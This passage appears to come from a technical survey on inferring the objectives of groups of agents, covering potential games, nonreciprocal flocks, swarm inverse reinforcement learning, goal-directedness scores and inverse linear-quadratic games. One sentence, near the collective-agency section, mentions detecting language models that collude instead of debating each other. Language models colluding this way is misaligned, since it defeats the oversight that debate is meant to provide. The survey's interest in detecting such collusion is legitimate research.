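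Checking the largest individual errors as well as the average partly solves this problem. If a model normally predicts an agent's steps to within 5%, an error as large as a whole step stands out. The same error would go unnoticed in Gutleb's fish data, where the models left almost 90% of the variation in acceleration unexplained. Two events are enough to show that the model is missing something, but they give very little evidence about what triggers it. At the same rate, collecting 100 examples would take 50,000 steps.

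### Accurate on familiar data, wrong on new data

The matrix with entries of 0.3 and −0.3 predicts every step of the run from −5 and 5. But from 0 and 10, it predicts −3 and 3, when the agents actually move to 2 and 8. The midpoint stayed at zero throughout the training run, so the fitted matrix predicts a midpoint of zero from any starting positions.

Simplified models of neural networks can fail in a similar way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on tasks such as matching nested brackets. They then simplified the networks' internal states, either by keeping only the leading patterns from an SVD or by grouping similar states into clusters. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on data similar to the training data, but matched them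 less well on tests that required generalising to new structures. In some cases only the original network handled the new examples correctly, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

A simple model can still work on new data if it has the right form. De Silva and colleagues trained their method on groups of 10 self-propelled particles, over a period too short for the particles to start milling. They then used the learned forces to simulate 100 particles for five times as long. The simulated group formed a mill, as the real one did, although individual particles didn't always follow the correct paths. The training runs had covered enough positions and velocities to determine the forces, and the equation could represent every force acting on the particles.

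## Does a group of agents have an objective of its own?

A group of agents may not be optimising anything as a whole, even if each agent has an objective and an analyst has correctly recovered every agent's interaction rule. A group can also pursue an objective that none of its members has.

### When everyone descends the same function

Take two agents on a line at positions x₁ and x₂. Agent 1 moves at speed x₂ − x₁ and agent 2 at speed x₁ − x₂, so they approach each other. Let V be half the squared gap between them:

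V = ½(x₂ − x₁)²

If agent 1 moves up slightly, V falls at the rate x₂ − x₁, which is also agent 1's speed. The same is true of agent 2. The pair therefore follows the steepest descent of V, and we can predict every movement correctly by assuming that they are minimising V. A function like V is called a potential function.

If agent 2 instead flees at speed x₂ − x₁, agents starting at 0 and 10 both move up at speed 10, and the gap between them stays at 10. Agent 1 descends V while agent 2 climbs it, so each behaves as if it had an objective. But the pair doesn't follow the steepest descent of any function. If it did, for some function W, the effect of x₂ on agent 1's speed and the effect of x₁ on agent 2's speed would both equal −∂²W/∂x₁∂x₂, but they are 1 and −1.

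The general test is the same. If fᵢ is the speed of agent i, and the rules are smooth and defined everywhere, a common function exists exactly when

∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of agents i and j

For a linear rule, this means that the influence matrix K must be symmetric when the measurements are positions. The K fitted earlier to agents A and B is symmetric. But an inaccurate K can give the wrong result. Truncating those agents' data to one pattern made their estimated influences on each other unequal, which would wrongly suggest that they have no common function.

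The test is also slightly too strict. If agent 1 approaches at twice the speed, the two effects are 2 and 1, yet both agents still lower V. Two agents can have a common function in this looser sense whenever the effects have the same sign. With a linear rule, a complex eigenvalue rules out even this looser kind of common function, because a group that always lowers a common function can't oscillate. This applies to rules that set velocities. A pendulum can swing back and forth around its lowest point because it has momentum. Real eigenvalues don't prove that a common function exists, since the chasing pair has them too.

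### Potential games

Monderer and Shapley developed the equivalent idea for games in 1996. In an exact potential game, a single function P of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If the number of possible actions is finite, players who take turns improving their own payoffs must end up at a Nash equilibrium, because P rises every time and can't rise forever. But if one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, one of them always wants to change, so the game has no potential.

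P can be very different from the players' total payoff. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching to defection gains an agent 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. P is therefore 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Two selfish agents will both defect, which maximises P but reduces their total payoff from 6 to 2. An observer who assumed that the group's goal was to maximise P would predict its behaviour perfectly, although both agents would be better off if they both cooperated, which minimises P.

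Many interactions combine shared and opposed interests. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) splits the interaction between two agents into a symmetric part, which affects both in the same way, and an antisymmetric part, in which one gains what the other loses. Only the symmetric part fits a common objective. The same split applies to an influence matrix. If agent 1 has a weight of 0.3 on agent 2, and agent 2 has a weight of −0.1 on agent 1, the symmetric part is 0.1 and the antisymmetric part is 0.2 in one direction and −0.2 in the other. The antisymmetric part is larger, so the interaction is mostly one agent chasing the other.

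### What groups without a common function do

Physicists call an interaction reciprocal if the force on each particle is equal and opposite to the force on the other. Interactions between animals or robots are often nonreciprocal, for example when a bird follows a leader that can't see it. *When does nonreciprocity matter?* (2026) describes the members of nonreciprocal groups as following their own "selfish energies". Because these energies conflict, the group may keep moving indefinitely instead of settling into a state that suits every member.

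Agents with a limited field of view may be unable to pursue a common objective, even if they would all benefit from it. *The XY model with vision cone* (2024) simulates a grid of arrows, each of which sees only the neighbours in front of it. When each arrow lowers an energy that counts only the neighbours it sees, the system never reaches equilibrium. The system does reach equilibrium when the arrows lower the total energy instead, but to do that, each arrow must also take account of the neighbours that see it, including those it can't see.

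*Non-reciprocal phase transitions* (Fruchart, Hanai and colleagues, 2020) studies two populations of agents, A and B. A agents turn toward the direction of B agents, while B agents turn away from the direction of A agents. No arrangement satisfies both rules, so both populations can end up turning in circles at a constant speed, with a fixed angle between them.

With only one agent of each kind and no noise, the circling usually doesn't last. If A turns toward B's heading with strength p and B turns away from A's with strength q, the angle between their headings shrinks at a rate of (p − q) times its sine. The circling continues only if p and q are exactly equal. If p is larger, A catches up, and both agents stop turning once they point the same way. A recording that began at that point would look just like a recording of two agents that both have the goal of aligning.

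In a large population, noise keeps restarting the chase, and the interactions between agents turn these separate chases into a steady rotation of the whole group. Fruchart and colleagues found that the average time before the rotation reverses grows exponentially with the number of agents. This persistence might make circling look like a goal, but no agent is trying to circle. *Breakdown of Emergent Chiral Order and Defect Chaos in Nonreciprocal Flocks* (2026) describes how the orderly rotation can break down in simulated flocks. Adding a small symmetric part to the interaction between the two species didn't change the overall behavior, provided that the antisymmetric part was larger.

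Behaviour can also suggest the wrong objective. In *Collective behavior in the nonreciprocal multi-species Vicsek model* (2025), agents align with other species at a fixed offset angle. Under some conditions the species separate, although the rule contains no repulsion. An observer might conclude that they were trying to avoid one another.

### One reward for a whole swarm

Even without a common function, a single reward may describe every agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that all agents are interchangeable, observe only their surroundings, and share one policy and one reward. It proves that every agent then expects the same future reward from a given observation, as long as the starting conditions don't favour any agent. This reduces the problem to finding the reward of a single typical agent.

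The method guesses a reward and trains a policy to maximise it. It then compares how often the trained and recorded swarms are in each kind of situation, adjusts the reward to favour situations that the recorded swarm is in more often, and repeats.

They first applied it to 200 Vicsek agents. An agent in the learned model observes only the angle between its own heading and its neighbours' average, and can turn by up to 60 degrees in steps of 10. The learned reward was high for small angles and low for large ones. A swarm trained on it reproduced the original flock's motion, both while the flock was forming and afterwards. A handmade reward given only for near-perfect alignment worked much worse, although both rewards encourage agents to align with their neighbours.

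The second test was the Ising model, here a 100 × 100 grid of atoms that each point up or down. Each atom takes the direction of most of its 24 nearest neighbours. The global energy is the number of neighbouring pairs that point in opposite directions. The learned reward again led to behaviour close to the original. But the reward was roughly neutral for atoms that pointed the opposite way to nearly all their neighbours, so it wasn't simply the negative of the energy. Šošić and colleagues consider this reasonable because such an atom's neighbours mostly point the same way as one another.

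The atoms do have a common function, the global energy. If 16 of an atom's 24 neighbours disagree with it and it flips, it has 8 disagreements instead of 16. Its neighbours also have 8 fewer in total, so the global energy falls. As long as atoms flip one at a time, any flip that reduces an atom's own disagreements lowers the global energy. In the Vicsek model, a turn that aligns an agent with its neighbours may not improve alignment overall, because it may take the agent into a group that is heading elsewhere.

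The learned reward alone can't distinguish these cases. Šošić and colleagues' method looks for a Nash equilibrium in which all agents use the same policy, which need not be the best policy for the group. Two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma would perfectly fit a local reward for their own payoff, but we shouldn't infer from this that they are maximising their combined payoff.

Limited vision adds more ambiguity, because more rewards can fit the behaviour of agents who see only part of the swarm. Šošić and colleagues prove that any reward that makes a policy optimal for agents who see the whole swarm also makes it optimal for agents with a partial view, but the reverse doesn't generally hold. They also can't rule out that a central controller is directing the agents, and they assume that all agents share a reward, which excludes groups in which some chase and others flee.

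### Robots near the forbidden areas

Šošić and colleagues needed a swarm that already behaved as desired. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (*Show me what you want*, 2023) instead gave their method, Demo-Cho, five examples of where 20 robots should end up. Demo-Cho uses the robots' distances to marked areas and to one another in these examples to infer an objective for the whole group. It then designs the robots' software to achieve that objective, although each robot still senses only its surroundings.

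The experiments covered four missions, such as gathering in a home area. In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as two methods that were given the true objective, although it used 50 times as many simulation runs. All three did worse on real robots, but Demo-Cho still did about as well as the better of the other two.

In one mission, the robots had to spread out while avoiding three forbidden circles. An obvious objective would reward distance between robots and penalise closeness to the circles. The objective that Demo-Cho inferred mainly rewarded having robots near each circle, yet the swarm performed satisfactorily apart from two outliers. Perhaps this worked because the circles were in different parts of the arena, so placing robots near all of them spread the group out. An auditor who read only the inferred objective might conclude that the designers wanted robots near the forbidden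 circles.

### Doesn't everything optimise something?

Any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, or under one that rewards exactly that behaviour, so it is uninformative to say only that a group optimises something.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, reply that an objective is informative to the extent that it helps predict behaviour. For a single choice, they model an agent with objective U as picking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected U). At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at large β it almost always picks the action with the highest expected U. Their goal-directedness score is the average log probability that the model, with the best-fitting β, assigns to the agent's actual choices, minus the average log probability of those choices if actions were picked at random.

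Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With U = 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the measure does not distinguish between maximising U and minimising it.

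A constant reward scores zero because it predicts random behaviour at every β. A reward for doing exactly what the agents did would fit any behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues define objectives over outcomes instead of actions. The analyst has to choose which outcomes to consider, and the score may be misleadingly low if the one that matters isn't among them.

The method can also search for the objective that best predicts behaviour, but this may not be the true one. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region on a small grid. As they made the region larger, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The search still found a narrower objective with a high score, which rewarded only the nearest squares of the region. An auditor could mistake this objective for an unintended goal, when the agent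 was only taking the shortest route.

To calculate the score, the analyst needs both recordings and the ability to run other policies in the same environment, to find out what an agent with the supposed objective would do. The score applies only to the situations tested.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. Their example is a mouse that might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Much of this is not a serious problem for an auditor, since swapping the cheese for other food would distinguish some of these goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings.

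Their example of two mice raises a bigger problem for groups. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, so the analyst can no longer evaluate one mouse against a fixed environment. Game theory can handle this, but the analyst has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing, which may be what an auditor is trying to find out. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

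### When the group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies the predictive standard to the group itself. Under this standard, a group counts as a single agent if a simpler model, in which one agent pursues one objective, correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions.

Their first example is actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, so neither is maximising the reward itself. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent maximising the reward correctly describes a one-step version of the pair. In the chase, by contrast, each agent had an objective but the pair had none.

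They also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen cares about both national and worldwide pollution. The question was whether treating the countries as five agents would predict how pollution changes when the citizens' preferences change. The table compares the errors, added up over the countries, with those from assuming that nothing changes:

| Voting system | Error, countries as agents | Error, assuming no change |
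|---|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result mostly checks the fitting procedure, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a national preference of exactly the form the model assumes. The median vote is a better test because success wasn't guaranteed. Under a random dictator, each country follows the preferences of a randomly chosen citizen each time, so no stable objective predicts its choices. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test a model that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, which might do just as well. The experiment therefore shows that treating countries as agents can work, but not that it is necessary.

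The two standards can give different results for a flock. MacDermott and colleagues' score for "align with your neighbours" should be well above zero for a Vicsek agent, because that objective predicts its turns much better than guessing. But Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial agents, whose policy stays the same whatever the consequences of their actions. A Vicsek agent is trivial in this sense, because it would keep averaging its neighbours' headings even if alignment became harmful. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group made only of such fixed parts can't be a nontrivial agent, provided the simpler model keeps all the information the group's actions depend on.

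Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework to find out whether a group of language models is acting as one agent, for instance when models collude instead of debating each other as they should. They haven't tried it on such a group.

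## Which objectives would produce a given interaction rule?

If an analyst has recovered a group's interaction rule exactly, the next question is which objectives would make that rule optimal for each agent. For a single agent, engineers call this problem inverse optimal control. It is closely related to IRL, but usually models the agent as controlling a physical system to minimize a cost function. With several agents, the analyst has to find a cost function for each one so that their rules together form a Nash equilibrium.

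Researchers understand this problem best for linear-quadratic games, in which the state changes linearly and the costs are weighted sums of squares and products of states and actions. If the other agents follow linear rules, an agent's best response is also linear, so a fitted influence matrix is a suitable input for inferring objectives. But even a matrix estimated without error is consistent with many objectives.

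### Three objectives behind one rule

Take again agents 1 and 2, which approach each other on a line. The gap between them, d = x₁ − x₂, changes at the rate u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their velocities. The analyst observes the rule

u₁ = −d, u₂ = d

so each agent has a gain (speed per unit of gap) of 1.

Suppose agent 1 is minimising the integral over all future time of

q d² + u₁² + s u₂²

where q is how much it dislikes being apart from agent 2, and s is how much it minds agent 2's effort. Its own effort has a weight of 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would change nothing about its behaviour.

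Since agent 2 moves at speed d, the last term equals s d². Agent 1 therefore faces a cost of (q + s) d² + u₁², and the gap changes at the rate u₁ − d. Let P d² be the lowest total cost it can achieve from a gap of d. If agent 1 acts optimally, the cost it pays at each moment exactly matches the fall in this future cost, and no other action does better:

min over u₁ of [(q + s) d² + u₁² + 2P d (u₁ − d)] = 0

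The minimum is at u₁ = −P d. Substituting this gives q + s = P² + 2P. The observed gain is 1, so P = 1 and

q + s = 3

Any q and s that add up to 3 will do. Here are three choices, along with an agent that has no objective at all:

| Agent 1 | s | q | Gain with agent 2 moving | Gain with agent 2 held still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its partner's costs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Indifferent to its partner's effort | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
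| Profits from its partner's effort | −1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Has the rule wired in | none | none | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows what happens if agent 2 is held in place and agent 1 recomputes its best policy. Agent 2's effort is then zero, so s no longer matters, and agent 1's best gain is √q. Agent 1 closes the gap fastest if its objective rewards agent 2's effort. When agent 2 can move, that objective gives agent 1 a reason to keep the gap open, because a wide gap makes agent 2 work harder, so only a strong dislike of the gap can explain why agent 1 approaches at all.

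The differences appear only if agent 1 re-optimises. Until it learns that its partner is stuck, it would keep a gain of 1, as it would under the wired-in rule.

The three objectives also differ in whether the observed rule is best for the group. If both agents have q = 2 and s = 1, they are minimising the same cost, and the observed rule is the best they could do together. If both have q = 3 and s = 0, each using a gain of 1.73 would lower their combined cost from 2 to 1.73, starting from a gap of 1. So even a perfectly known rule doesn't show whether the group is cooperating as well as it could.

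If both agents have q = 4 and s = −1, any two gains that add up to 2 form a Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 could stand still while agent 2 does all the work, or the other way round. An analyst who knew these costs exactly still couldn't predict how the agents would divide the work after a restart.

### Why knowing the rule makes the equations easy

For larger groups, let x be the list of all state variables and uᵢ the action of agent i. The state changes at the rate

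dx/dt = A x + Σⱼ Bⱼ uⱼ

where the matrix A describes how the state would change if nobody acted, and Bⱼ describes the effect of agent j's action. Agent i's cost is the integral of

xᵀQᵢx + Σⱼ uⱼᵀRᵢⱼuⱼ

Qᵢ contains agent i's costs for the state, Rᵢᵢ its cost for its own effort, and Rᵢⱼ its cost for agent j's effort. In the two-agent example, these are q, 1 and s.

Each agent follows a linear rule uᵢ = Kᵢx, where Kᵢ consists of agent i's rows of the influence matrix (with velocities in place of movements per step). Write H = A + Σⱼ BⱼKⱼ for the matrix that moves the state when everyone follows their rule. If H makes every disturbance die out, the rules form a Nash equilibrium when each agent has a symmetric matrix Pᵢ that satisfies

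Qᵢ + PᵢH + HᵀPᵢ + Σⱼ KⱼᵀRᵢⱼKⱼ = 0

RᵢᵢKᵢ = −BᵢᵀPᵢ

These are the coupled Riccati equations. The first ensures that xᵀPᵢx is agent i's total future cost, and the second ensures that the agent can't lower this cost by changing its action.

Finding the rules from the costs requires solving for every Kᵢ and Pᵢ at once, which is hard because the unknowns multiply one another and there can be several solutions. In the inverse problem, the rules are given, so H and every Kⱼ are known constants. The equations are then linear in the costs, and each agent's costs appear only in its own equations. For agent 1 in the example, H is −2, so the first equation is q − 4P + r + s = 0, where r is the agent's cost for its own effort. The second equation gives P = r, and substituting this into the first gives q + s = 3r.

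Because the equations separate, the agents' behavior would be the same even if agent 1 shared its partner's costs while agent 2 benefited from agent 1's effort. Once the rule is known, learning agent 2's exact objective gives no further information about agent 1's.

The number of possible costs grows much faster than the number of equations. If the state has n variables and agent j controls mⱼ numbers, agent i has

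½ [n(n + 1) + Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ + 1)]

separate cost parameters but at most n × mᵢ equations. For a group of 50 agents with 50 state variables and one control each, that is 1,325 parameters and at most 50 equations per agent.

An analyst can get a single answer by allowing fewer kinds of cost. If the analyst assumes that agent 1 cares only about the gap and its own effort, the answer is q = 3. But the analyst would then report q = 3 for all three versions of agent 1 and be wrong about two of them.

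### Can every rule be an equilibrium?

If no costs could explain some rules, finding that a group's rule can be explained would at least be informative. In *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Huang, Zhang and Zhu (2022) look for a way to test whether such costs exist that doesn't require finding them first. They extend Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on the same question for a single controller.

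They study a design problem in which a leader wants selfish players to adopt a certain rule and can set the players' costs to bring this about. They prove that the leader never needs to make one player's cost depend on another's effort, which players might consider unfair, because a cost on the shared state can produce the same equilibrium. In the example, the leader can replace any q and s with q + s and 0. This is convenient for a designer, who needs only one set of costs that works, but it means that an auditor can never use a linear rule to prove that an agent cares about another's effort.

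One of the test's two parts is a circle criterion. When the state is a single gap, this criterion compares the squares of the rates at which the gap changes with and without the agent's action. Agent 1's approach makes the gap close at a rate of 2 instead of 1, so the difference between the squares is 4 − 1 = 3, which is the value of q + s. If the difference is negative, penalties alone can't explain the agent's behaviour.

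For example, suppose agent 1 chases with a gain of 2 while agent 2 flees with a gain of 1. The gap closes at a rate of 1, but would close at a rate of 2 if agent 2 stood still, so agent 2's difference is 1 − 4 = −3. Huang and colleagues don't allow negative costs for the state, so they would conclude that the pair's rule can't be a Nash equilibrium. Allowing negative costs gives the obvious explanation that agent 2 likes being far from agent 1. (It could also profit from making agent 1 work.)

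Agent 1's difference is exactly 0, so the other part of the test matters here. With a cost of 0 for the gap, agent 1 would incur no cost by doing nothing, but the gap would grow forever. If the definition of equilibrium considers only policies that eventually close the gap, a gain of 2 has the lowest cost and the Riccati equations hold, so agent 1 chases hard even though the gap itself has no cost. If agents may also choose policies that let the gap grow, agent 1 would prefer to stand still.

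Huang and colleagues' example of a rule that no costs can explain depends on the same distinction. It has three state variables and two players. The equations hold if player 1's state cost is the squared difference between the first two variables, player 2's is the square of the first, and all effort costs are 1. The rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium under the paper's definition, which considers only deviations that keep the system stable. The rule fails the second part of the test because player 1 could save effort by letting the state grow in a direction that doesn't add to its state cost.

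If costs can be negative and deviations are again limited to stable ones, the test excludes very few rules. When each agent controls a single number that affects the state, every linear rule that keeps the system stable is an equilibrium for some costs. An analyst can choose any positive effort cost, find a Pᵢ that satisfies the second Riccati equation, and calculate Qᵢ from the first. In this case, finding costs that explain a rule is no evidence that the agents are optimising anything.

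### Costs with the wrong sign

Several recent methods calculate the whole set of possible cost functions or show how to move within it. The algorithm in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (Martirosyan and Cao, 2023) fits each player's rule by least squares. Starting from the analyst's guess at the costs, it keeps the effort costs fixed and adjusts the state costs until the observed rule is an equilibrium.

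In a test with three players and two state variables, player 3's true cost penalised the square of each variable with a weight of 1. The algorithm returned weights of −13.4 and −0.4, which appear to reward the values far from zero that the player was trying to avoid. The recovered costs still reproduced the player's rule closely, with gains of 0.238 and 0.125 instead of 0.233 and 0.130. The state weights compensated for errors in the initial guess, which had given player 3 an effort cost of 1 instead of 4 and too large a penalty on the other players' effort.

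Martirosyan and Cao also give a general formula for exchanging one kind of cost for another without changing anyone's rule. If agent i's cost for agent j's effort falls by some amount, agent i's state cost must rise by that amount times the square of agent j's gain. The gain was 1 in the two-agent example, so the exchange was one for one. In one of their tests, player 1 has a gain of about 6.26 on the first state variable. Lowering player 2's cost for player 1's effort from 0 to −1 therefore requires raising player 2's cost for that variable from 1.6 to 40.8.

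Random disturbances don't remove the ambiguity either. Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear—Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, consider noise that grows with the state and with the players' actions. This changes the equations, since a player now has a reason to avoid large actions that create more noise. But in their example, which has two players and a single state variable, each player still has three cost parameters and one equation. For player 1, the equation works out to about

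Q₁ + 1.46 R₁₂ = 2.73 R₁₁

which has the same form as q + s = 3r. Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of costs for each player and combined them into a million games. The observed rule satisfied the equilibrium conditions in all of them, to within rounding error. They allowed only positive state and own-effort costs and didn't allow players to profit from each other's effort, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on strange objectives.

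### Who is helping the driver?

*Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (Kumar and Reddy, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer could matter. A human and an automated system steer the same car at 20 metres per second, each by applying torque to the steering. The state consists of the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading error, and its steering angle. The steering angle depends directly on the sum of the two torques, which is an algebraic constraint rather than an equation for how something changes over time.

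The automation's true objective penalises the driver's effort with a weight of 1.0. When Kumar and Reddy solved the inverse problem, one solution gave this weight as −0.709. Both objectives are consistent with the observed steering, but an auditor who took the solution literally would wrongly think the automation's objective was to make the driver work harder.

The recovered costs also allow a second equilibrium that the true costs don't. In it, the human corrects heading errors 3.6 times as strongly as before, while the automation steers in the opposite direction. Anyone using these costs to predict the pair's behavior might predict the wrong equilibrium.

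The problem remained when Kumar and Reddy assumed simpler costs, with terms for the square of each state variable but not for products of different variables. The true costs had this form. The new solution reproduced the observed behaviour, had only one equilibrium, and gave the automation a correct positive weight for the human's effort (0.34). But the automation's weight for heading errors was −1.355 instead of 2.0, so larger heading errors would lower its cost.

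The algebraic constraint makes the ambiguity worse. Each player has eight cost parameters. Three independent state variables would give up to three equations per player, but the constraint leaves only two independent variables and so at most two equations.

Kumar and Reddy also show that an inverse method can infer the wrong costs when the analyst gets the dynamics wrong. When they modeled the steering angle as responding gradually to the torques and applied a standard inverse method, the resulting costs led to four equilibria, none of which matched the observed steering. The method had attributed an effect of the car's mechanics to the players' preferences. A simulation with the correct dynamics would expose this error, but an auditor who had the correct dynamics probably wouldn't have made it.

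### How a deadline helps

All these examples assume the agents plan for an unlimited future, which makes their gains constant. Agents with a deadline gradually change their gains as it approaches, because closing the gap is worth less effort when little time is left to benefit. The same costs must produce the gain at every moment, so the changing gains can provide enough equations to separate those costs.

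Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same costs, the task ends at a known time, and there is no extra penalty for the gap that remains at the end. With τ units of time left, each agent's gain is tanh(qτ) for the three pairs of q and s in the table. All three gains are close to 1 when the deadline is far away. But when a quarter of a unit of time remains, the gain is 0.46 for agents that share costs, 0.64 for indifferent agents, and 0.76 for agents that profit from each other's effort. The agents still follow a linear rule at every moment, but the gains near the deadline distinguish the three objectives without any intervention.

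*Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method for games with deadlines. The method estimates each player's gains separately at every time step from repeated runs, then combines the equations from many steps. If these equations are varied enough, they determine each player's costs up to an overall scale.

This condition is demanding because each player's controls must be able to push the state in every direction. An agent that can push the gap meets it when the gap is the whole state. An agent in a flock that controls only its own movement would not meet it if the state includes every agent's position.

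Günther and colleagues tested a game in which both players could push both state variables directly. They recorded 20 runs, recovered the costs, and simulated the game again with them. With 20 time steps, the largest error in the average state was 0.19% of its maximum, and the largest error in the average actions was 6%. With all 500 steps, these errors fell to 0.0005% and 0.005%. They take this as evidence that the recovered costs were accurate, but they compare only trajectories, and the examples with unlimited time show that very different costs can produce identical trajectories. The evidence that these costs are right therefore depends mainly on the uniqueness condition.

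A deadline also helps only if the analyst knows when it is and the costs don't change before then. Many groups have no such deadline, or start over as soon as they finish a task.

### Learning the dynamics and the costs together

The inverse methods above mostly require the analyst to know how actions affect the state. *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* (Liang, Hao and Mou, 2023) uses a Koopman model to learn these effects from the same recordings it uses to infer the costs. The method covers a single controller whose state and actions are in the data. It assumes the controller's cost is a weighted sum of features, such as squared distance from a target and squared effort. The method finds the weights, but the analyst has to list the features.

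It first trains a neural network to find the observables, then fits a linear model that predicts their next values from their current values and the action, and converts the predicted values back into states.

The method finds the weights from conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet. For each time step, it introduces unknowns called costates, which measure how much the total future cost would change if the state changed slightly. On an optimal trajectory, a small change in the action has no net effect on the total cost, because a higher future cost cancels any reduction in immediate cost. The Koopman model gives the action's effect on the next state. The conditions are then linear in both the feature weights and the costates, so least squares can solve for both together. As more segments of the trajectory arrive, the method updates the Koopman model and then the weights.

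Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor drives toward the upright position. The cost had three features, with true weights of 2, 1 and 1. Larger neural networks gave better estimates:

| Hidden nodes in the network | Squared angle error | Squared angular velocity | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,254 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| 1,670 | 1.93 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 2,086 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

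They also prove that the estimates converge to the true weights, but only for an infinitely large network, a time step that approaches zero and observables that reproduce the states perfectly. The proof assumes that a model that predicts accurately along the recorded path also has the right derivatives. That isn't generally true in a system with several state variables, because a path shows how the system changes only in the direction it travelled.

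Using the method on a group would raise further problems. An analyst could apply it to one agent at a time and treat the other agents' rules as part of the dynamics. For agent 1, the gap d would then change at the rate u₁ − d. But agent 2's speed u₂ always equals the gap, so the features d² and u₂² are always equal, and no method could find more than the sum of their weights.

Like DMD with control, the method also can't separate a system from its controller if the action is a fixed linear function of the observables, as it is for an agent that always follows u₁ = −d. The pendulum's controller had a time limit, so its response could change during the run. For an agent with a constant linear rule, the analyst would have to know the dynamics already or disturb the agent's actions. Martirosyan and Cao add such disturbances to the players' controls in the version of their algorithm for unknown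 dynamics.

Liang and colleagues assume perfect measurements and leave noisy data to future work. Noise is a bigger problem here than in ordinary prediction. This kind of method minimises violations of the optimality conditions, and Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) cite a result that doing so can converge to the wrong costs when the data are noisy. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, they develop an alternative that first corrects the statistics of the recorded states and actions for noise, and they prove that its estimates converge correctly. It requires repeated recordings and a known noise distribution, and it too assumes a single decision-maker and a list of cost features chosen in advance.

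Another approach uses Koopman observables to turn a nonlinear system into a bilinear one, in which actions can multiply observables as well as add to them. This can represent an action whose effect depends on the current state, such as a push that works only at close range. Wang and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind require quadratic cost functions and don't account for noisy observations.

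## Can more observation or intervention settle which objective is right?

Even for a single agent, many objectives can explain the same behaviour, and a constant reward fits any recording. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, and it needed an extra rule to choose among rewards that fit equally well.

A constant reward is easy to rule out if the agent clearly prefers some actions to others, but reward shaping is harder. In this kind of shaping, every state s has an arbitrary bonus Υ(s), and moving from s to s′ adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the agent's reward. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Each state's bonus is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so in the long run these terms cancel, except for the bonus of the starting state, which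 no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

### An agent that seems to have no preferences

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out exactly how much freedom remains in the choice of reward. It assumes the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Such an agent follows a softmax rule, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total future value of that action. A higher λ, called the temperature, means more random choices. This assumption makes behaviour more informative, because the odds between two actions show how much the agent prefers one to the other as well as which one it prefers.

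Even so, every reward of the following form explains the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × avg v(s′)

The average is over the states s′ that action a can lead to, and v can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and that v is then the agent's value function, which is the total it can expect from each state onwards. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free.

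Suppose an agent can be at home or away, and at every step it either stays or moves, each half of the time. It might have no preferences. But if its temperature is 1 and its discount factor is 0.5, it would behave in exactly the same way with these rewards:

| Where the agent is | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 2 |
| Away | 0 | −1 |

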